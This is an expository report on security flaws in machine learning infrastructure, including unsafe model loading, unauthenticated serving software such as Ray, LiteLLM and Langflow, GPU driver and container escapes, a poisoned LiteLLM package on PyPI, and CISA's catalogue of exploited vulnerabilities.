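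4. For the most common frameworks, they checked whether the code loaded the model in a way that would trigger the specific flaw the scanner had reported.

In the first step, the researchers found 21,313 references in 5,040 projects, covering 3,757 (22%) of the flagged models. They also found references in 1,239 apps hosted on Hugging Face, and 419 models that other people had built from flagged ones.

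These totals overstate the danger in some ways. The most frequent name, with 976 references, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. The second, with 594 references in 449 projects, belongs to a model for judging the sentiment of a text. One of these projects, the office automation tool Activepieces, refers to the model in a TypeScript file, and TypeScript doesn't load Python pickles. Activepieces probably has another server run the model. Also, not every flagged model is an attack. The list includes YOLO11, an image model from Ultralytics itself, so many flags may mean only that a file uses a format or feature that could carry malicious code.

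In other ways the totals are too low, because the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. Unsafe formats also carry over to models built from earlier ones. Of 24 models built from the sentiment model, only four had moved to safetensors.

None of the recurring patterns included a check that the file was authentic, such as comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, with a known value. Where code had an "if" statement before loading, the statement decided which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. The fourth step found 553 ways of loading a model that matched its reported flaw:

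| How the code loads the model | Cases | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers `pipeline`, Ultralytics `YOLO` | 272 | None offered, by the study's account |
| Transformers `from_pretrained`, PyTorch `torch.load` | 261 | Omitted or turned off |
| Keras loading functions | 16 | Safe mode not specified |
| TensorFlow loading function | 4 | SavedModel loaded directly |

The first two rows cover 533 cases of unsafe loading. In 49% of these, developers omitted or disabled an available safeguard. In the other 51%, the function they called offered no safeguard. Separately, 48 cases in Transformers code explicitly allowed a model's own Python files to run.

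The 49% probably includes some code that is now safe. Nguyen and colleagues counted any use of `torch.load` that did not mention `weights_only`, but PyTorch has applied that restriction to those calls by default since version 2.6. The same call can be dangerous with PyTorch 2.5 and harmless with 2.10. Keras's safe mode is also on by default, and `from_pretrained` chooses a safetensors file if the model has one. It would be more useful to count calls that omit `weights_only` separately from calls that turn it off, because a developer who writes `weights_only=False` stays exposed after every upgrade.

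The study also has no comparison group, because it examined only models that a scanner had flagged. It therefore doesn't show whether developers are more careless with these models than with others, or whether they knew about the warnings. Hugging Face displays a warning on the model's page, but a program that downloads the model by name doesn't display it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding the warning to the download function. Code for Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks uses the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models, so changing those functions would reach developers who use any of these frameworks.

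## How can serving and orchestration software let an attacker in?

An attacker who can send messages to serving or orchestration software may not need a malicious model file. Developers built many of these programs for private networks and assumed that anyone who could connect was allowed to use them.

### The trusted network

TensorFlow includes a server, `tf.train.Server`, that lets several machines share one job. It is separate from TensorFlow Serving. According to TensorFlow's security policy, the built-in server accepts connections from anywhere, sends its messages unencrypted and runs any graph of operators it receives. Anyone who can connect can therefore run code with all the permissions of the account that started the server.

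The policy gives performance as the reason. Machines that train a model together exchange large arrays at every step, and encrypting the arrays takes time. Performance is a weaker reason for leaving out a password, which the server could check once per connection. Convenience probably mattered too, since the machines often belonged to a single team and a password would have to be set up on each one. PyTorch's distributed features depend on the same assumption.

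The address on which a program listens determines who can reach it. A program listening on "localhost" accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on every network interface accepts them from any machine with a route to it, possibly the whole internet. Engineers change this setting for ordinary reasons, such as linking two machines or viewing a dashboard from home, and a missing firewall rule then exposes the service. An attacker who takes over one of the thousands of laptops on a large company's internal network can also connect from there.

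*From MLOps to MLOops*, which the security company JFrog presented at the Black Hat conference in 2024, calls dangers that come from a program's intended design "inherent vulnerabilities". These usually get neither a patch nor a CVE number. Under TensorFlow's policy, for example, attacking an exposed `tf.train.Server` does not count as exploiting a vulnerability, though it would be much easier than exploiting most of the memory errors in the project's 432 advisories.

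### Ray

Ray is built to accept programs, called jobs, over a network and run them on a group of machines. For years it did not check who had sent a job. CVE-2023-48022 covers this lack of authentication.

Ray's maintainers dispute the record, citing their documentation, which states that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". JFrog's researchers call this condition unreasonable because very few people who install Ray can enforce it. They add that, according to the company Oligo Security, attackers had already exploited the flaw on thousands of servers.

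The CVE Program's rules partly support both sides, because they treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities but allow exceptions for well-documented ones. The attacks show that a warning in the documentation failed to protect many owners, though they don't settle the dispute. The dispute may have made things worse, since some vulnerability scanners skip disputed records and would not have alerted the owner of an exposed server.

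Another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affects developers who run Ray on their own computers, where no outsider can connect directly. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes an attack that goes through the developer's web browser:

1. The developer visits a malicious website, or an ordinary one with a compromised advertisement.
2. The attacker changes the internet address behind the website's name so that it points to the developer's own machine. This trick is called DNS rebinding.
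3. Browsers tell websites apart by name, so the browser now treats the local copy of Ray as part of the attacker's site and lets the site's scripts send it requests.
4. Ray tries to reject requests from browsers by checking whether the sender's description of itself starts with "Mozilla". In Firefox and Safari, a script can change that description.
5. Ray accepts the attacker's job and runs it.

Ray's developers disclosed the flaw in November 2025 and fixed it in version 2.52.0. About nine months later, in August 2026, CISA listed it as exploited and gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix. Listening only on localhost is not enough protection, because a browser on the same machine can relay an attacker's requests.

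### vLLM and LMCache

Large models often run on several GPUs or machines, so the processes in serving software have to exchange data. Many use ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a convenient Python function for receiving any kind of object. The function loads the object with pickle, which can run code as it does so. Anyone who can send a message to a process that uses this function may therefore be able to run commands on its machine.

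LMCache speeds up vLLM by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed. In one mode it runs as a separate server, and vLLM's worker processes connect to it without logging in. One type of message contains a pickle, which the server unpacks before it checks the message's type, so the check comes too late to stop an attack.

JFrog disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that JFrog's score of 9.8 applies to a server that other machines can reach. The server listens only on localhost by default, but LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on many machines, made it listen on every network interface. An engineer who copied the example could expose the server without realizing it.

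LMCache's developers have since fixed the flaw. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which reproduces an advisory of 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as safe. That version replaces pickle with a format called MessagePack and accepts only approved types of data. Neither The Hacker News nor OffSeq reported any attacks, but JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to check whether someone had already attacked their server.

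vLLM's developers had faced the same problem in 2025. Two of their advisories concern Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between machines. The flaw in OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), from March, has a score of 9.0, and the one in OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), from April, has a 10.0. Both involve pickle data arriving over unprotected connections. The scores differ only because the March scorer assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network with some existing privileges, while the April scorer assumed an attacker anywhere with none. Scores for flaws like these depend heavily on how far the scorer trusts the network.

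vLLM's developers left one such flaw unrepaired. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) rates its severity at 8.0. The flaw affects an old version of vLLM's engine, and only when that engine splits a model across several machines. The old engine has been off by default since vLLM 0.8.0, so the developers advised anyone still using it this way to secure the network instead.

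The same mistake appeared in so many programs partly because developers copied code. Oligo Security found it in serving software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang, and saw that whole files had been copied between projects. The Hacker News (2025) traces the problem to CVE-2024-50050, a vulnerability in Meta's software for its Llama models that has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Several of the projects received their own CVE numbers, so CVE totals count the original mistake more than once.

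The problem continued after it was publicized. In 2026 Orca Security described two flaws in SGLang that let an outsider run code if the operator had opened certain features to the network. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy, another serving program, also checked an object's type only after unpacking it. Its developers fixed this in version 0.16.0.

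An attacker doesn't always need access to internal connections. Before version 0.30.0 of vLLM, released in September 2026, one ordinary request to the model could crash the engine if the request contained a malformed setting and the engine was connected to a separate LMCache server. That flaw, CVE-2026-105756, has a score of 6.5 and doesn't allow code execution.

### Langflow

The boxes that users connect on Langflow's canvas can contain Python code, which Langflow has to run. Several flaws have let strangers make Langflow run their own code.

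CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in a feature that checked the code in a box for errors. To check the code, the server ran the lines that define functions. Python computes some values when it runs those lines, such as a parameter's default value, so an attacker could put a command there, and the server would run it. The feature did not require a login until version 1.3.0. In May 2025, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

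Langflow's default setup could automatically sign a visitor in as an administrator, so requiring a login did not necessarily keep attackers out. That default is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach but dangerous on a public server.

CVE-2026-33017, disclosed in March 2026, was a similar flaw in another part of Langflow. The program lets users publish an application for anyone to try, so the feature that runs published applications can't require a login. But the feature also let visitors send their own definition of the application to use in place of the stored one, and it ran any Python code in that definition. The developers fixed this by running only the stored definition.

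The security company Sysdig recorded attacks on this flaw about 20 hours after its disclosure. Nobody had yet published a working exploit, so the attackers probably built one from the advisory. Few companies can test and install an update that quickly.

A malicious website could also take over a visitor's Langflow account through CVE-2025-34291, because Langflow accepted requests from other websites' scripts along with the visitor's login cookie. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoy servers that imitated Langflow, LiteLLM and similar programs and attracted sustained attacks. The attackers had evidently studied this kind of software closely, since their tools were adapted to the inner workings of each program.

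### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway that holds a company's secret keys for model providers, can also record prompts and answers, enforce budgets and connect models to tools. An intruder can steal the keys and read everything that passes through the gateway. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the security company Wiz.

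In 2026, CISA added at least three LiteLLM flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported that CISA added CVE-2026-42208, which has a severity score of 9.3, in May after attacks in late April. The security company Brandefense (2026) reported that CISA confirmed attacks on CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June. CISA added CVE-2026-59822 on 2 September.

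LiteLLM's tool feature, which uses MCP, accepts either a LiteLLM key or a login through an outside service such as GitHub. In CVE-2026-59822, the code treated any token that was not a valid LiteLLM key as one from an outside service and let the request through without checking, so any invented token worked.

An intruder could then use whichever tools the company had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for low-risk tools, but its examples included internal knowledge bases, which may well contain confidential documents. Shriki confirmed that the bypass worked on hundreds of public servers, and Wiz's decoy servers recorded attacks that used it. LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixes the flaw. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 September to act, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

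Shriki also found CVE-2026-59821, which let an attacker with administrator access run code with full control of the machine. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own Python rules for checking prompts and answers, and an attacker could put other commands in a rule. On about 295 (9.6%) of the 3,074 public servers in the study, anyone could become an administrator because the server accepted a default master key or required no login.

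A LiteLLM administrator can also tell the gateway to forward requests to any address, including an internal one from which a cloud machine gets its own credentials. An attacker who gains administrator access can therefore steal those credentials, even from a fully updated server. LiteLLM's developers do not regard this as a vulnerability and have not blocked it.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found two more flaws, which Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, described in October:

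- **CVE-2026-35029:** LiteLLM did not check whether a user had permission to change its settings. Anyone with an account could change them and make the gateway load malicious Python code.
- **CVE-2026-59823:** An attacker could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain the providers' keys.

Version 1.83.9 had already fixed both, so companies that installed 1.84.0 after CISA's September notice were protected before the details came out.

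Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow (which finds documents for models) and Kestra (which runs workflows). The attackers got in by different routes but had similar aims: to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victim's computing power. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers have used exposed AI servers to run agents that attack other organisations. Zenity's decoy servers also recorded attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure.

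LiteLLM's developers have responded by changing how they release repairs. On 6 October they finished fixing a critical flaw that could let an outsider become an administrator on servers with an enterprise licence. They gave the repair privately to enterprise customers and published it only on 27 October because, they say, anyone can now ask an AI model to study a public repair and work out which flaw it fixes (LiteLLM, 2026). They called the trial a success and plan to make the arrangement permanent for the most severe flaws.

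The delay made sense because the flaw affected only paying customers. If a future flaw also affects the free version, its users could remain exposed while paying customers already have the fix. The developers are considering how to include free users. It would also be harder to keep such a flaw secret, because LiteLLM is mostly Python and any customer who receives a fix can read it. In the trial, the developers struggled to reach every customer, and the private period lasted a week longer than they intended.

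Installing every new version immediately is also risky. On 21 October, during the private period, LiteLLM's release system published a compromised version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to stolen access tokens.

### Triton, MLflow and other platforms

JFrog's researchers examined six popular open-source platforms for managing machine learning work, and their findings led to more than 20 CVE numbers. By default, three of the platforms, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, let anyone on the network run code by submitting a pipeline, the series of steps that prepares data and trains a model. As with Ray, an attacker would be using a normal function of the software. JFrog says most such cases never receive a CVE number.

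The researchers also tested how much damage a malicious model could do once uploaded to a server. KServe keeps models well separated, and the researchers could not get from one to another without exploiting a further flaw, such as one in the operating system. Seldon Core ran all its models in one container, so a malicious model could steal the others or alter their answers.

CVE-2024-27132 is a flaw in how MLflow handled "recipes", which are text files of settings. A malicious recipe could make MLflow output a script that then ran in the user's browser. Such cross-site scripting flaws usually let an attacker act as one visitor to a website. But many data scientists use MLflow in Jupyter, a web application for writing and running Python, where a script on the page can add and run Python code. The flaw therefore gives the attacker control of the machine that runs Jupyter. Cross-site scripting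 was the most common type of flaw in Girnus and colleagues' count of AI vulnerabilities, so many of the flaws they counted could be more serious in Jupyter than cross-site scripting usually is.

JFrog counted 38 critical and high-severity CVE records for MLflow in two years, far more than for Jenkins, an older program that automates software builds. JFrog's researchers blame the youth of machine learning platforms and AI experts' usual lack of security expertise. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Huntr was paying people to find flaws in machine learning software during that period, and MLflow was a popular target.

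The kinds of flaws are better evidence than their number. A missing permission check, a login that accepts any token and a feature that runs a stranger's code are well-known mistakes that experienced web developers routinely test for. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck, quoted by Palmer, calls the LiteLLM flaws "familiar application security failures". Haste is a plausible cause, since these programs gained features quickly, but inexperience or a belief that only colleagues would connect could also explain them.

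These mistakes are unusually dangerous in software that runs code for its users. A missing permission check in an online shop might reveal somebody's orders, but an attacker who gets past the login in Ray, Langflow or MLRun can run code without needing a memory error or any other flaw.

Nvidia's Triton server had a more technical problem, which researchers at Wiz disclosed in August 2025. The attack combined three flaws in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python:

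1. The attacker sends an oversized request, and Triton's error message reveals the name of a private area of memory.
2. Triton has a feature that lets programs share memory with it to save time. The attacker gives it the private area's name, and Triton does not check whether an outsider should have access.
3. The attacker can now read and change data that Triton uses internally, which can lead to control of the server.

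Nvidia fixed the flaws in version 25.07, and no attacks were known by then. The shared-memory feature exists for speed, which is also why TensorFlow's server lacked checks. The feature was safe only as long as outsiders could not learn the name of the memory region.

### Which defaults have changed?

Some developers have made their software safer for people who never change a setting.

| Software | Earlier default or example | Change |
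|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's built-in server | No authorization or encryption | None; the policy restricts it to internal use |
| Ray | No authentication | Version 2.52.0 added access tokens but left them off by default |
| vLLM | One internal service listened on every interface | Since version 0.8.5, it listens only on the private address that the operator sets |
| LMCache | Example deployments listened on every interface; official containers ran with full system privileges | Version 0.5.6 examples use localhost, and containers run with fewer privileges |
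| LiteLLM | Every user was an administrator if nobody had set up a login | Fixed together with CVE-2026-59821 |

The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-47277, came from a default in PyTorch. Operators could specify a private address for the service, but the PyTorch component that vLLM used listened on every network interface regardless, so an operator who followed the instructions could still expose the service. Three parties reported the flaw independently, according to OSV.

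Ray's tokens are optional, which limits how much they help. The people most likely to turn them on have read the security instructions and may already have a firewall. Making tokens compulsory would protect other users too, but would break existing programs that connect without one. PyTorch's developers faced a similar choice over the restricted loader for model files.

A safer default does little for servers that are already running. If an engineer copied LMCache's old Kubernetes example into a company's configuration, the old setting remains after an upgrade to 0.5.6. The new version no longer unpacks pickles from the network, but the port stays open to other machines until someone edits that configuration.

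## What risk comes from drivers, containers and borrowed code?

Even a password-protected server depends on a GPU driver, container software and thousands of packages that other people wrote. Flaws in these rarely appear in counts of TensorFlow or PyTorch vulnerabilities.

### GPU drivers

An operating system keeps programs apart by making them go through its core, the kernel, to access files and memory. Part of a GPU driver runs inside the kernel, where those limits do not apply, and handles requests from every job that uses the GPU. Someone with an ordinary account who finds a memory error in the driver may therefore be able to take over the whole machine, including other people's jobs. Containers do not prevent this, because all the containers on a machine share one kernel.

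On 7 December 2026, Nvidia disclosed CVE-2026-65152, a flaw in its Linux driver. The driver checks permissions incorrectly, according to Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, so a user without administrator rights can change read-only memory that a job shares with the host machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* describes another flaw, which gives an ordinary user improper access to GPU resources. A third affects the feature that divides one GPU into partitions for several users. Its unsafe initial settings can corrupt data or make the GPU hang when someone rearranges the partitions, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197*.

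Nvidia usually announces driver flaws in batches, together with flaws in vGPU, its software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. The table covers five of Nvidia's bulletins. The October figures come from heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* and a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council. The January count comes from Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) cover September.

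| Bulletin | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 5 high, including one scored 8.2 |
| January 2026 | 5 | Highest score 7.8 |
| May 2026 | 14 or 15 | Highest score 8.8 |
| September 2026 | 114 | 98 in the driver (63 high, 35 medium) and 16 in vGPU software, including one scored 9.9 |
| December 2026 | 1 | 8.8 |

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives the May total as 14, but Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) gives it as 15. Such discrepancies may become rarer because NVIDIA began publishing its bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats in October. Yearly counts can also easily go wrong. For example, all five January flaws have CVE numbers from 2025.

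The jump to 114 flaws in September is poor evidence that the driver suddenly became worse. The most likely cause is AI-assisted searching, since recorded flaws in all software also rose sharply over the same months.

Driver flaws tend to score lower than server flaws because CVSS gives fewer points to local attacks. A simple local attack from an ordinary account that does full damage scores 7.8, or 8.8 if the damage spreads beyond the driver. A simple network attack that does full damage and needs no account scores 9.8 even if the damage does not spread. Vulners lists 50 Nvidia bulletins from November 2025 to June 2026. Seven have a top score of 9.8, and neither of the two display driver bulletins is among them.

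Those scores can mislead the owner of a shared machine. In May 2026, Nvidia's bulletins for Triton and TensorRT-LLM, another serving program, had top scores of 9.8, one point above the driver's. But OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, told its members that the Linux driver flaws seemed the most relevant. Its users already have accounts and run their own code, so they could try a local attack. Cybersecurity Help rated every flaw in the driver bulletin "low", which may be reasonable for a computer with one trusted user but not for one that rents its GPU to strangers.

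A count of framework CVEs leaves out the 114 flaws from September, although a training job in TensorFlow or PyTorch may depend on that driver. Adding all 114 would overstate the danger, because some affect only Windows or particular products. The owner of a Linux training cluster needs to know which flaws affect the cluster's driver version and who can run jobs on its machines.

### The Container Toolkit

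A container normally cannot use the host's GPU, because the container hides the host's devices and driver files from the program inside. Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides access by running small helper programs on the host, outside the container, when the container starts. These helpers attach the GPU and the files it needs, which requires high privileges. They also process the container image, the package from which the container starts. On a cloud service, a customer may have written that image.

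CVE-2025-23266, with a score of 9.0, arose at this point. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the helpers took some of its settings from the image. A malicious image could use them to make the helper run the attacker's code with full control of the host. The attack needed no memory error, and Wiz's researchers carried it out with a three-line container description.

The attacker could then read, steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on a shared machine. CVE-2024-0132, which the same researchers disclosed in 2024, also allowed an attacker to take over the host from inside a container. The researchers had already used similar escapes to reach customers' data at Replicate, which runs models for other companies, and at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider.

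This attack can work even if a firewall blocks every incoming connection to the host. An attacker can rent space on the host, persuade an engineer to run a malicious image, or tamper with an image in a company's own repository.

Wiz, which sells cloud security, calls the flaw a "systemic risk" to AI. The phrase fairly describes what one attack could do on a shared machine, but it doesn't mean attacks were common. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* records no exploitation and no way to automate an attack, but total control if one succeeds. But CISA made that assessment the day after Wiz published its account, so it offers little evidence about later attacks.

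Nvidia published its bulletin 59 days after receiving the report, and version 1.17.8 of the Toolkit fixes the flaw. Wiz advises cloud companies to separate customers with a stronger barrier than containers alone, such as virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside the virtual machine. But this barrier can have flaws too. The one rated 9.9 in the September bulletin is in the Linux vGPU manager, the host software that shares a GPU among virtual machines.

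### The Toolkit at Pwn2Own

Wiz's researchers first demonstrated CVE-2025-23266 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where teams attack current software in front of judges and the organisers report the flaws to the software's makers. The researchers earned $30,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*).

Three entrants attacked the Toolkit at the 2026 contest, and two succeeded. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that an IBM researcher who competes as "chompie" broke it with a single flaw and won $50,000. A team from Interrupt Labs failed to get its attack working in time. The next day, Childs reports, a two-person team won $25,000 with a flaw that made the Toolkit use memory it had already released.

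The two successes in three attempts are evidence that skilled people could still find serious flaws in the Toolkit a year after Wiz's report. They don't measure how often attackers would succeed, because teams choose their targets and prepare for weeks, so most arrive with an attack that already works. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) adds that a real attacker would first need some access to the container environment. A flaw in serving software could provide it, and the attacker could then use a Toolkit flaw to reach the host.

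Each of these escapes adds one to a count of CVE records, the same as a division by zero in a TensorFlow operator. A count limited to frameworks leaves the escapes out.

### Inherited flaws

Frameworks contain a lot of code that their developers did not write, including libraries for reading images, compressing data and doing arithmetic. If a compression library writes past the end of an array when it unpacks a malformed file, a framework that uses the library may have the same flaw. Serving software that includes the framework inherits the flaw, and so does every container image built with that software.

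How easily a user can fix such a flaw depends on how the framework includes the library. If the library is a separate package, the user can usually update it without updating the framework. If the framework's developers have compiled a copy into the framework, an operating system update fixes only the system's copy, and the user has to wait for a new version of the framework or of the product that contains it.

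All 15 CVE numbers that Xiao, Li and colleagues obtained in 2017 were for inherited flaws. More recent examples come from other layers of the stack:

- **Redis:** Researchers found CVE-2025-49844, a critical flaw in this general-purpose database, through the AI category of the 2025 Pwn2Own contest. Many programs that have nothing to do with AI also use Redis.
- **LM Studio:** This program for running models on a personal computer is built on Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications. Trend Micro notes that it inherits many of Electron's problems. Two teams broke LM Studio in 2026.
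- **Linux:** In September 2026, Ubuntu's developers repaired the version of the Linux kernel that they supply for Nvidia systems. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026) lists flaws in 15 parts of the kernel, such as network drivers and file systems. Only one of the 15, a memory controller driver, is specific to Nvidia hardware.

The number of packages makes inherited flaws hard to track. The 48 projects in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* average at least 97 direct dependencies each, and about three fifths of the packages in the full stack are there only because another package needs them. Few companies would run all 48, so a typical installation is smaller, but even a company that uses only a few will have packages that none of its engineers chose. Many projects also allow old package versions with known flaws, as Liu, Hu and colleagues found for language models.

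A flaw in a shared library gets a single CVE number, under the library's name. A search for "PyTorch" will therefore miss a flaw in a library that PyTorch includes, even if the flaw puts every PyTorch user at risk.

A company can get a more complete list of vulnerabilities by scanning everything in its container images, but that list will overstate the danger. A framework may include a library and never call the flawed function, or call it only on files the company made itself. Somebody has to check whether an outsider's input can reach the flawed code, and a large image may contain hundreds of packages.

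### Poisoned packages

Attackers can also put malicious code into a package. Anyone who obtains a project's publishing password or token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python packages, can upload a new version, and other people's computers may install it automatically.

This happened to LiteLLM, the gateway for model providers, on 24 March 2026. The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, got in through a security tool:

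1. On 19 March they compromised Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to this step.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy. Through the compromised scanner, the attackers obtained the credentials that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish on PyPI.
3. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March they uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7.
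4. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. It included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM.
5. At 11:48 researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack. According to Integrity360, the malware had launched so many copies of itself by accident that it crashed their system.
6. At 13:38 PyPI's staff blocked the package, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for Britain's health service.

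The malicious versions were available for one minute less than three hours. Without the accidental crash, they might have stayed up much longer.

The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud accounts, remote logins and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that could fetch more malware (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*).

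Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reproduces an analysis by the security company Snyk, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day. That rate implies about 425,000 downloads in three hours. The number of victims was probably far lower, because one company's build system may download a package many times a day and many systems are set to install a specific older version. Three days later, attackers also released malicious versions of telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service.

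Removing the malicious version did not undo the damage, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it and a backdoor can remain after the package is gone. Sonatype, which tracks malicious packages, told victims to replace every key the malware might have reached and said that rebuilding the affected systems might be the safest course, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

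An attack like this may have no CVE record, because LiteLLM's developers had made no programming error. Snyk tracked it under its own record number. A review of LiteLLM's public source code would not have found the malware either. Researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog concluded that the attackers had added it only to the packages on PyPI, according to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*. A count of framework CVEs would also miss the attack because LiteLLM is not a framework. A count of coding flaws could just as easily miss the cryptocurrency miners that attackers planted in the Ultralytics package.

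A company can reduce this risk by specifying exact versions of its packages and waiting a few days before installing new ones. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would also have left a public Langflow server open to CVE-2026-33017, which attackers began to exploit about 20 hours after its disclosure.

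## Which components have attackers exploited, and which carry the most risk?

Attackers are known to have exploited software that connects models to tools and data more than any other machine learning component. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has at least 13 entries for programs built for machine learning, and nine are for Langflow and LiteLLM. None is for TensorFlow, although it has hundreds of CVE records.

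### Machine learning entries in CISA's catalogue

| Product | Entries | Dates added |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 6 | 5 May 2025; 25 March, 21 May, 7 July, 21 July and 4 August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | 3 | 8 May, 8 June and 2 September 2026 |
| Ray | 1 | August 2026 |
| MLflow | 1 | August 2026 |
| Marimo, a Python notebook program | 1 | 2026 |
| GPUStack, which manages groups of GPUs for running models | 1 | By 10 November 2026 |

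The Langflow dates are from *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026). The last three rows rely on *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026), *The advisory is the starting gun* (Security Unlocked) and *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

The total is a minimum because entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* name the product but have no label for AI, so this tally combines reports of individual additions and may miss some. The total also depends on what counts as machine learning software. On 2 September CISA listed flaws in Kestra, which runs workflows of many kinds, and Starlette, a Python library for web servers. Forkast counts both as AI infrastructure because software such as vLLM and LiteLLM is built on Starlette. Including them would bring the total to 15.

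Twelve of the 13 entries date from 2026. The 13 make up less than 1% of the catalogue, which had 1,592 entries in May according to AI Analytics' *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

In October 2026, RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* listed 432 CVE records for TensorFlow, none of them in CISA's catalogue, and counted public exploits for 260. But databases often use "exploit" for any page that shows how to trigger a flaw, as the NVD does for GitHub's advisory on the looping graph. Most of the 260 are probably short scripts that crash the program.

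### What the catalogue leaves out

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, adds a fourth condition in *KEVology* to the three that CISA publishes. The flaw must also matter to US federal civilian interests. CISA interprets this broadly to include critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments, but a tool that only hobbyists and small companies use might still not qualify.

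The need for a remedy also keeps some serious flaws out of CISA's catalog. Beardsley gives the example of BlackLotus, a Windows flaw that attackers have exploited but that was still missing in early 2026. It was left out because fixing it took effort and expertise, and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows. CISA has reason to be cautious because each entry creates work for more than 100 agencies.

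VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws can include those that have no remedy or no relevance to federal agencies. It has 12 Langflow flaws, twice as many as CISA's list, and often adds flaws earlier. VulnCheck was 118 days ahead of CISA in listing CVE-2025-34291 and 157 days ahead in listing CVE-2026-0770, according to dates from Reiter and colleagues.

VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real, vulnerable copies of programs. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 61 different flaws on these decoys in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws in its catalogue. Attackers successfully exploited the Langflow decoys more than 15,000 times using three flaws, two of which are not in the catalogue.

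Reiter and colleagues describe two of the break-ins. One attacker got into a decoy system on 20 May 2026 through a flaw in file uploads, and ten days later ran a program that collected passwords and keys and sent them out in about 20 seconds. The other attacker entered a different decoy in April and was mining cryptocurrency there by the end of May. In June this attacker switched off the system's activity log, used a second Langflow flaw and began scanning for more victims.

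VulnCheck listed the file upload flaw as exploited on 8 June, the day its engineers investigated the first break-in. The attacker had opened a command line on VulnCheck's own machine 19 days earlier. An ordinary company with a few servers and no reason to expect an attack would often take longer to notice, or never notice.

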